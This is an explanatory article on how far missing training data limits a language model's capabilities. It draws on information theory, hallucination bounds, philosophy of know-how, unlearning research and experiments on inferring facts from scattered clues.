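# Facts and skills: which AI capabilities are limited by training data and which are not

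## What it means for training data to limit a capability

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developers trained it on. Developers who want a model to lack a particular capability can therefore try to remove the relevant material before training starts, which is called data filtering. Whether filtering works depends heavily on what the removed material contained. Two harmless examples fall near opposite ends of the range from success to failure.

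A model cannot work out the exact year an obscure novel was published if that year appears nowhere in its training data. The plot may help it narrow the range, since a telephone call rules out 1800, but no rule leads from the plot to the year. The year is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no rule determines it and somebody has to observe it or look it up. A sum such as 48,317 + 26,905 is a systematic fact, meaning that it follows from rules. A model that can add will give 75,222 even if no document ever contained these two numbers together, which is quite possible because there are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Producing something stated in a source, as the model would have to do for the year, is called retrieval. Working out something that was not stated in any source the model saw, as it can do for the sum, is called reconstruction.

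### How information reaches a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. Pretraining is the long first stage that sets them. The training program runs through a body of text, often trillions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights hold whatever adjustments improved prediction, rather than the documents as files. Some of these adjustments may amount to a memorised sentence, and others to a general procedure for adding numbers.

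Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. These examples can include facts that a filter kept out of the pretraining data.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The grades give the model information even though they aren't documents. If a scorer marked the model's guesses at the novel's year as right or wrong, the model would learn the year after enough guesses. More usefully, a model can find by chance a method that works but that no document describes, and training will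 then make the model more likely to use it.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so new information can then reach it only through the prompt or through tools. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies with a request. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a system for running code. A tool can return a fact that somebody has written down, carry out a computation, or provide feedback while the model works, such as a failed test or a measurement.

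A model works closed-book when it has only its weights and the question, and open-book when it also has documents, search or other tools. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied the closed-book case with questions much like the two above. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and small mathematical problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model. For each question, they estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the output, then searched the 500 most influential for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger. They almost never found it for the mathematical problems, even when it occurred elsewhere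 in the 5 million documents.

So models do seem to draw on their training data differently to produce the year and the sum. But the study's mathematical tasks were easy, chosen because the models already got at least 80% of them right, and its influence scores only approximate the effect of removing a document and retraining the model.

The effect of missing training data is harder to determine in the open-book case. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) count as knowledge any information available to a model, whether it is in the weights, the prompt or documents the model can retrieve. They use a toy example to argue about unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. In the example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger so thoroughly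 that the model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on tigers. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals, so it can reason about tigers once a user describes one in the prompt. The problem applies as much to filtering training data as to unlearning, because no removal can be more complete than never having trained on the material.

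This is an argument, not an experiment, and Shumailov and colleagues grant that models cannot perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone. Somebody also has to write the description. A few words are enough to describe the tiger, but a prompt can supply the novel's year only by giving it or something that implies it, in which case the user already had the answer. How much the missing data matters in open-book use therefore depends a good deal on how much information the user or the tool has to supply.

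### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) drew a version of this contrast in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do things, and denied that anyone could build the second out of the first. He imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player can memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

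Ryle argued that adding more maxims does not help because it leads to a regress. A pupil may understand an argument's premises and conclusion but not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see it, and the teacher can go on adding such truths forever. The pupil lacks the ability to move from some facts to others, and for Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is having that ability. He drew a lesson about teaching: "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." By discipline he meant exercises, with examples and correction.

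*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) rejected the division and argued that knowing how is a species of knowing that. On this account, a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way. Grammar offers some support, since "knows how to swim" looks much like "knows where to find an Italian newspaper", which clearly means knowing the answer to a question. In response to the regress, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports the reply that only intentional actions draw on know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a clumsy person who trips does not. The regress therefore never starts if a truth can come to mind unintentionally.

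A swimming lesson poses a harder problem for Stanley and Williamson. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way she could swim too. The pupil believes it but still doesn't know how to swim. Defenders answer that she grasps this truth by looking, while knowing how requires grasping it in a practical way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that this "practical mode of presentation" either is obscure or reintroduces know-how under another name.

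The dispute matters less for training data than one might expect, because both sides accept that someone can have heard every sentence about swimming and still be unable to swim. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) describe skill as a disposition to form the knowledge that suits each situation. A good conversationalist, for example, knows at one moment that she should speak and a minute later that she should stop, and an archer has no general formula for how to pull a particular bow in a particular wind. So even if all knowledge is knowledge of truths, a skilled person comes to know truths that nobody supplied in advance. Applied to models, "skill" likewise means the ability to carry out a kind of task on new cases.

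Most real tasks need both facts and skill. After brain surgery, the neurological patient HM could not form new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. Many writers took this as proof that skill runs on a separate system, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that HM could do the task only after someone reminded him what it was at the start of each trial. Programming also needs both. A programmer has to know the names of functions in a software library, which are arbitrary facts because the designer could have chosen other names, and also needs the skill of putting functions together so that a program works.

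### Four kinds of missing item

Very different kinds of things can be missing from training data. The four categories below are a working division for this question, not an established taxonomy.

Some items missing from the training data are easy to derive. In an example from Ryle, a man has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley, and someone tells him how far Nettlebed, a village on the way, is from Henley. If the distances are 23 miles and 5 miles, it follows that Nettlebed is 18 miles from Oxford, even if nobody has written that down. Ryle's point was that the man might recite his list of distances perfectly and still fail to do the subtraction, which Ryle called having knowledge in the museum and not in the workshop. An item is therefore easy to derive only for a person or system that has the skill to derive it.

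Other facts missing from the training data can be derived, but only with heavy computation. The 3,481,207th prime number follows from the definition of a prime, which appears many times in any model's training data. Finding it by hand, or in a model's written-out reasoning, would take an impractical number of steps, but a short program can find it quickly. A model's ability to give this number therefore depends far more on tools and computing time than on the data.

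A third kind of item is underdetermined, meaning that what is known leaves several answers open. A cook with a new oven knows the recipe and roughly how ovens behave, but this knowledge fits a baking time of thirty minutes as well as one of forty. The cook can't settle the question by thinking more, and needs either feedback, such as from a skewer in the cake, or a record left by someone who has already used that oven.

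The last kind is the arbitrary item, such as the novel's year. It is the extreme case of underdetermination because the known facts are consistent with many answers, and the right one can usually be found only in a record, not by experiment.

The same item can move from one kind to another. If the training data omits the novel's year of publication but includes its author's date of birth and, elsewhere, the fact that she was forty when it came out, the year is easy to derive to within about a year. A filter that removes every direct statement of an arbitrary fact may therefore leave enough scattered clues to recover it.

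### "Not trained on", "does not know" and "cannot do"

People often confuse three claims about a model: that its developers did not train it on X, that it does not know X, and that it cannot do X.

It is hard to tell whether something was in the training data when the data runs to trillions of tokens. Ruis and colleagues point to earlier work in which checks for matching strings of words missed rephrased test questions in the training data, and those questions still affected the scores.

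What a model knows depends on which sources of information are counted. In a closed-book setting, only the weights count. Under Shumailov and colleagues' definition, the prompt and any documents the model can retrieve also count, so a model that didn't know what a tiger was knows it once the prompt or a retrieved document explains it.

The third claim is about performance under particular conditions, meaning the tools, time, attempts and feedback available. Philosophers have had trouble distinguishing it from the second. A reviewer of Stanley's book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many of them confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play, though some philosophers would say she also keeps a general ability and lacks only the circumstances in which to use it. In another example, Susie can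 reliably annoy Joe without knowing how. She smokes to annoy him, but he doesn't mind the smoke. He is annoyed by the way she taps the packet, which she does without noticing.

Both patterns occur in models. A model that can write a correct program for finding primes but has nowhere to run it is somewhat like the pianist. If a model guesses the novel's year a few hundred times, it will probably be right once, but it doesn't know the year in any useful sense.

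Each step from one claim to the next can therefore fail separately. If the novel's year is missing from the training data, the model won't know it unless it learned the year some other way, but it may still know the answer to the sum if that is missing. A model that doesn't know an answer can't give it in a closed-book test with one attempt, but may be able to with a search engine. A failure doesn't show that the information was missing from the training data, since a model may fail on something that was there.

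There are three views on how much missing training data limits what a model can do, and experiments with filtered data can test them. The first view is that a model cannot recover a missing fact, because reasoning cannot add information that the model never received. Information theory makes this argument precise. The second is that a model can work out whatever follows from principles it has learned, even after a filter has removed every statement of the result. The third is that a model also needs practice in applying those principles, which it gets from the training data, so its performance on a missing subject depends on how much related practice was left in.

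## The view that a missing fact stays missing

The view that reasoning cannot recover a missing fact can be proved in information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. The proof applies in full only when the data contains no information about the fact, which is a much stronger condition than never stating it.

### The strict argument

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a fact F could take several values f, each with probability p(f), its entropy is

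H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f),

where the sum runs over all the possible values. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. When F has N equally likely values the formula reduces to log₂ N, so the publication year of a novel that could have come out in any of 64 years has an entropy of 6 bits. A fact that is already certain has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between F and the training data D it is

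I(F; D) = H(F) − H(F | D),

where H(F | D) is the entropy that remains, on average, for an ideal reader who has read all of D and drawn every possible conclusion from it. If D gives only the author's date of birth and her age at publication, two possible years are left. If they are equally likely, 1 bit remains, so D contained 5 of the 6 bits about a year that it never states.

Now suppose F can affect the model M only through D. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, but these have nothing to do with F. The data processing inequality then holds:

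I(F; M) ≤ I(F; D).

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that D and M jointly carry about F:

I(F; D) + I(F; M | D) = I(F; M) + I(F; D | M).

The second term on the left, the information about F that M adds for someone who already has D, is zero because M depends only on D and on chance. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(F; M) cannot be larger than I(F; D). If D contains no information about F, the model contains none either, regardless of its size or how long it reasons.

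Models also receive information after training, through the prompt P and through feedback B, which here includes anything a tool returns. The same argument applies to all the channels together. The information about F in the model's answer cannot exceed

I(F; D, P, B) = I(F; D) + I(F; P | D) + I(F; B | D, P).

The strict limit applies to the total, in which each term counts only what a channel adds to the ones before it. Two channels that are uninformative separately can still be informative together. Suppose a training document gives the last six digits of the sum of a secret code and a random number, and the prompt gives the random number. Neither alone reveals anything about the code, but a model with both can subtract to get it. A developer who checks each channel separately could therefore wrongly conclude that the model can't get the code.

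### A six-digit code

A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so its entropy is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. A model with no information about the code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on a single try, however capable the model is. If three of the digits leak into the training data, about 10 bits remain and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

If the model now has a checker that marks each complete code right or wrong, it can go through the 1,000 remaining codes and will find the right one after about 500 tries on average. Each mark gives it very little information. The first carries about 0.011 bits, because it was almost certain to be "wrong".

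A checker that marks one digit at a time lets the model find the three missing digits in at most 30 tries, ten for each digit. The first mark carries about 0.47 bits, roughly forty times as much as the first mark from the previous checker. Both checkers have supplied the same 10 bits by the time the model has the code, but the second does so in far fewer tries. Anyone who claims that a model cannot find something therefore needs to specify how many attempts it gets and how detailed the feedback is.

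The inequality does not rule out any sum, because the answer has no remaining entropy for a reader who knows how to add. The definition also assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computation. Real models have limited computation, so they can improve by working out more of what follows from the information they already have. This is how AlphaZero could become strong at chess from the rules and games against itself, without any outside facts about good play. The strict argument therefore applies only to questions whose answers the data does not determine.

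### How often a model must be wrong about arbitrary facts

A model that lacks a fact may still produce a plausible false statement in its place, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate of hallucination for arbitrary facts, such as that one Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The minimum does not apply to systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, because the paper found no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong.

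It also applies only to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group statements by how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of the model's output as it does of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model has to match the frequencies in real text to predict it well.

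The next step uses a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The estimate is the share of the sample that occurs exactly once. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about people's lunches, and 200 of them occur only once. Then about 20% of future statements about lunches will be new. A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is called a monofact, and the share of such facts, here 20%, is the monofact rate.

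A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its output on lunches to statements that it has not seen. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. In symbols, with n training documents and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

false-statement rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − (3/δ) × (true statements ÷ false statements) − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

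With a monofact rate of 20% and a calibration error of 2%, the minimum is roughly 18% if the last two terms are small enough to ignore.

The derivation assumes that documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and that each contains at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes that all the training statements are true and that the possible false statements greatly outnumber the true ones. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker bounds for roughly regular cases. Regularity more or less assumes the view that a missing fact stays missing, because the data then gives no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits, and Kalai and Vempala accept that it might then hallucinate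 less.

The minimum also depends on the assumption about false statements. Even 364 wrong birthdays for each right one are too few, because with δ at 1%, the third term of the bound is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the minimum disappears. The figure of 18% makes sense only for facts with an enormous number of plausible alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that the minimum cannot be much higher in general. They describe a program that produces a random unseen statement at the monofact rate and otherwise repeats statements from its training data. This program would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and makes false statements no more often than the monofact rate.

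The bound is a lower limit for an idealised model, not a forecast. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) considered treating it as an equation with precise weights for the monofact rate and miscalibration, but the weights varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

### Prompts and "I don't know"

The 2023 result concerns text that a model produces without a prompt, and the model has no way to decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both questions and the answer "I don't know". In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set. The monofact rate becomes the singleton rate, which counts questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an actual answer. The new minimum is

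error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error,

with a probability of at least 99%, where N is the number of training examples. It requires only a weaker kind of calibration, measured at a single level of probability.

This version works for birthdays. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, so it subtracts about half a percentage point from the bound, compared with 82 points in the earlier version. With a billion training examples, the next term subtracts about another half point. If the singleton rate is 20% and the calibration error is 2%, the minimum error rate is about 17%.

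The 2025 proof instead uses classification. A language model can sort valid statements from invalid ones by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task, minus some correction terms. The model can't reliably sort statements about birthdays that the training data omits, because there is no pattern to learn.

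Sorting can also fail for reasons other than missing data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The number of Ds is a systematic fact, and Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to a poor model for the task.

They also stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers with a calculator could answer the questions it covers and return "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in the sense the bound requires.

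In practice, further training often fails to produce this behaviour, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most of the popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always gives a higher score on average than admitting ignorance. For the six-digit code with three digits leaked, a guess earns an average of 0.001 points. Under their proposed alternative, developers might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and that a wrong answer loses 9 points. The same guess would then lose almost 9 points on average.

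Better grading could reduce false statements, but it would not supply missing facts. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked for the code has no more information about it than one that makes up six digits.

### Between arbitrary and systematic

Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never produce an arbitrary true statement that was not in its training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) that this does not fit science. A conjecture about a new material does not follow from known rules the way a sum does, but existing knowledge makes some conjectures far more plausible than others.

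They therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and divide statements into three bands. The observed band contains the statements in the training data. The candidate band contains unseen statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. Given the data, each is true with a probability between two values, α and β. The arbitrary band contains all other unseen statements, and regularity still holds there. In this theory, a discovery is a true statement from the candidate band.

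This leads to what Uzunoglu and colleagues call an exchange rate. When a model produces candidates, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one false statement per discovery. At 10%, it makes nine. This result follows almost directly from the definition of the band, so it is more a reminder that guessing produces errors than a finding about language models. The ratio also leaves out false statements from the arbitrary band, so the real ratio is lower.

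Their theory also gives a ceiling on discovery:

discovery rate ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + a small sampling term).

With the earlier figures and β = 0.5, this is 0.5 × (20% + 2%), so discoveries can make up at most about 11% of the model's output. A corresponding floor depends on leakage, the share of the model's unseen statements that fall in the arbitrary band:

discovery rate ≥ α × (1 − leakage) × (monofact rate − calibration error − small terms).

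If α is also 0.5 and half of the unseen statements leak, the floor is 0.5 × 0.5 × 18%, or 4.5%. Both bounds hold only if the groups used to measure calibration never mix candidates with observed statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so these percentages only illustrate how the formulas work.

The monofact rate appears in both bounds. In the 2023 theory, a high monofact rate means more false statements. Here it also means more room for discoveries, because both come from what the training data does not cover.

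### Tests with materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between monofacts and discovery in two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose training data ends in June and August 2024 respectively. For the materials test, they trained the models on the November 2024 contents of the Materials Project, a public database, and tested them on formulas that first appeared in its September 2025 version. The model received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal's geometry that did not identify the atoms, and had to name the exact formula.

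They counted an example as a monofact if its combination of elements appeared exactly once in the training set. They built training sets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. They first trained the models on 10,000 examples to give formulas directly, then on 4,000 more with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. Each stage went through its examples once.

The main measure was pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The results for gpt-oss-20b after both stages were as follows.

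| Input | Monofact rate 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal geometry | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without crystal geometry | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain was between 6 and 7 points with or without the geometry, and most of it came in the upper half of the range.

The genomics test used 200-letter stretches of human DNA that affect gene activity. Each model received a stretch and a desired change in activity in three types of human cell, and had to identify the single edit that produced the change. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 examples, then on 4,000 with reasoning, and tested them on other examples held out at random. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training sequence shared more than 150 letters with it. Both models recovered the exact edit more often when the monofact rate was higher. This was true after both training stages, and with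 either one attempt or sixteen.

A training set with more monofacts might also be more varied, which could explain the rise in discovery. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and changed only how many of these appeared once. Discovery still rose as the monofact rate went from 0% to 40%. More reasoning at the time of use raised the scores, but the trend remained. When the model went through the second-stage data three or five times, discovery stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose, although calibration error grew.

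The results support the trend better than they support the theory's explanation of it. According to the theory, more monofacts should make a model produce more unseen statements, both true and false. This happened on held-out materials from the same database version as the training data. But on the later materials, which supplied the table's scores, 98% to 99% of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, and the gain came from a shift from false formulas to correct ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the theory need not hold there, because the later materials contain a different mix of elements. In that case, though, the theory doesn't explain the improvement in the table.

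"Discovery" also has a narrow meaning in these tests. The model has to reproduce a recorded answer, so a different material with the right properties counts as a failure. The tests could also overcount discoveries, because a formula can appear in a paper before it enters a database. But Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the original models predicted the test materials less well than the training materials, and that 72% of the test materials had combinations of elements absent from training.

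Even so, these formulas fall between arbitrary and systematic facts. Chemical constraints, such as the need for electric charges to balance, rule out most combinations of the listed elements but usually leave more than one. The conditional entropy H(F | D) is zero for a systematic fact, equal to H(F) for an arbitrary one, and somewhere in between for a candidate formula. The data processing inequality still holds, because data about other materials carries information about the new one. A filter that removed every mention of a material therefore might not stop a model from naming it.

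Any information still missing has to come from another source. When a model makes 16 attempts, someone must still test the candidates, which these experiments did by comparing them with the recorded answer. The prompt can also supply the missing information. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-20b half of a reasoning text that Claude Opus 5 had written with the correct formula in view, its pass@16 score rose from 27.8% to 56.4%. With the whole text, it reached 97.3%.

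### Rare facts and recall

The data processing inequality sets only a maximum on what a model can retain from its training data, and the model can retain much less. If a novel's publication year appears in one document out of billions, the model may still not be able to give it.

The main evidence for this view comes from studies by Razeghi, Kandpal, Mallen, Sun and their respective colleagues, published between 2022 and 2024. According to a summary by Uzunoglu and colleagues, these studies found that models recall facts much less reliably when those facts are rare in the pretraining data. Larger models still showed a significant gap between common and rare facts. The studies tested models several generations behind today's, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for the size of the gap now.

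Kalai and colleagues give a more recent example, based on a single question. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. All three made up a title. ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002, while DeepSeek answered Harvard in 2005 and Llama answered MIT in 2007. Kalai and colleagues add that large models seldom make errors about facts that appear often in training data, such as Einstein's birthday, but they did not test this.

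A model can also fail to recall a fact that appears more than once in its training data. Kalai and Vempala noted that models often invented references to books and articles, although most real references appear in several places, such as other papers' bibliographies and their authors' CVs. Their monofact argument does not explain these errors. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else it has to learn.

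A developer may be able to reduce a model's closed-book recall of a rare fact without finding every copy in the training data, but guaranteeing that the model cannot recall or infer the fact requires removing every copy and every clue.

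## The view that what follows from known principles can be rebuilt

Information theory also supports the opposite view, provided the missing fact follows from something the model has learned. If F is a consequence of the training data D, an ideal reader of D has no uncertainty left about F:

H(F | D) = 0, and so I(F; D) = H(F).

D then contains all the information about F, even if no document states it. The data processing inequality still holds, but it no longer prevents the model from deriving F, and the only remaining limit is computation.

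Suppose a filter removes every text about sundials. On a flat dial whose pointer is parallel to the Earth's axis, the shadow t hours after noon makes an angle θ with the noon line, where

tan θ = sin(latitude) × tan(15° × t).

On a horizontal sundial at latitude 50°, the three o'clock line is about 37° from the noon line. This follows from trigonometry and the Earth's rotation of 15° an hour, both of which appear many times in any general training set. A model that can do the geometry could mark out a working sundial without having seen a description of one.

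DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is probably the best-known example of how far computation alone can go. It became better than any human player without learning from human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a puzzle for information theory. The rules and the training method fit into a short program, while the trained network takes up megabytes. Yet by the usual measures the network contains almost no information beyond that program, because an ideal reader could run the program to get the network.

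Chess is an unusually favourable case, though. Its rules determine the result of every game, so AlphaZero could test any idea about good play by playing it out, as often as its computing time allowed. A model that knows only some of the rules of a subject can't reliably test its ideas this way.

### How computation produces usable information

Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by measuring information for an observer with limited computing time. Let X be the data and T the time allowed. Consider every program P that runs within T and gives a probability to each possible version of the data. The best one, P*, minimises

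|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure this observer can learn from it. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to this observer. A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes it as well as any other can. A string that just repeats 01 has little of either.

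Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each one was a row of 64 cells that were either on or off, and at every step a fixed rule set each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps from random starting rows, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving slowly.

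In all three cases the rule and the first row determine the last row, so the conditional entropy is zero. The information was available under rule 30 too, because a short program could get every row right with 64 × 48 = 3,072 updates. The trained models either didn't find the steps or couldn't carry them out.

A problem can also be much harder in one direction than in the other. With eight steps of rule 30, models learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as information theory allows, but they fell short of that limit when working backwards. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. The product still determines the primes, so the conditional entropy is also zero here. A fact that follows from the training data may therefore take a model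 one line of work to derive, or be completely out of its reach.

Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, but high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. Their theory explains how a model can gain usable knowledge by reasoning, without new outside data, but it doesn't predict which removed facts a given model will recover.

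### Why the parts stay behind

A developer could try to remove the principles along with the result, but Shumailov and colleagues explain that this would also damage other knowledge that depends on those principles. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. In their tiger example, features such as "big" and "striped" are axioms and the animals are theorems. Removing those two axioms along with the tiger would damage what the model knows about zebras.

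Shumailov and colleagues add that it is hard to foresee what a model could infer from a set of harmless facts, so a developer can't easily list everything that must be removed. They conclude that developers also need to screen requests and responses, though they expect screening to have limits too.

The tiger example supports this view less than it appears to, because a tiger can't be derived from its axioms the way a sundial can be derived from geometry. An animal can have or lack each of the example's six features, which gives 64 combinations, and the axioms don't determine which of these animals exist. The example therefore describes a user restoring a concept through the prompt rather than the model working it out alone.

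Traces of the removed subject may also remain in the data, which would worry developers more. A filter that caught every article on sundials would probably leave a good deal of geometry, tables of the sun's height and novels in which somebody tells the time from a shadow. Together these nearly describe a sundial. A model would combine them using abilities such as geometry and planning, which also make it useful for other work. On this argument, a developer would have to remove the underlying science or make the model worse at reasoning in general to rule out reconstruction.

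Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, uses the term "forget-closure" for the material that would have to be removed for a given result. The forget-closure includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of facts from which a reader could work it out. Taken literally, this definition also includes a theorem's axioms, since they imply the theorem. Yang avoids this by choosing some axioms that the model may keep, so the boundary of the closure depends partly on that choice.

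Yang is interested in using the closure to test scientific ability. A researcher would remove the closure of a known result from a model, then check whether the model can derive the result again from the permitted axioms and tools. Yang suggests starting with theorems, whose proofs a program such as Lean can verify. Yang also suggests a well-known algorithm for finding a word in a long text, where hidden tests can check both correctness and speed.

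This would be the most direct test of the view, but Yang's paper is a proposal with no results. Either outcome could also be hard to interpret. The model might succeed only because the removal was incomplete, since other work that Yang cites found that a little further training can bring removed knowledge back. If it failed, the reason might be that removing so many intermediate results had also damaged its ability to reason about the subject.

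### Inferring a fact from scattered clues

Researchers have tested a related ability, combining clues from many training documents when no single one gives the answer. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the clues are not in the prompt. In an early test, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, on data that depended on a hidden value, then asked the models about that value.

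In their Locations task, the hidden value was the identity of a city. The documents gave the distance or direction between a place with a made-up label, such as "City 50337", and a known city. The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers left out all known cities within 2,000 km of a hidden one, so that a model couldn't find the answer from a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances, so that the figures wouldn't exactly match those from pretraining. Each model trained once on about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, none of which named the city or gave any other information about it.

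When asked afterwards which city the label stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use the answer to identify a food common in the city, giving the right food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. It did this without writing out any reasoning.

The other four tasks used more abstract hidden values. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

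| Task | What the training documents contained | Hidden value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single coin tosses | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned the right way between a 70% and an 80% bias |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as x + 14 | The definition of each function | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
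| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions, with no names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each 0 or 1 | Average probability of 80% on the right value |

In the Coins task, distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. Each document contained far too little evidence for this, so the models had to combine evidence across documents.

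In the Functions task, models could also work out the input from the output, though they had seen only the opposite order in training. Earlier studies had found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Treutlein and colleagues suggest their models avoided this problem because they had already learned to invert functions in pretraining. The models were much weaker at combining two hidden functions. They beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting functions.

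The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it write out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the hidden values during training, rather than recalling a few examples and working from those when they answered.

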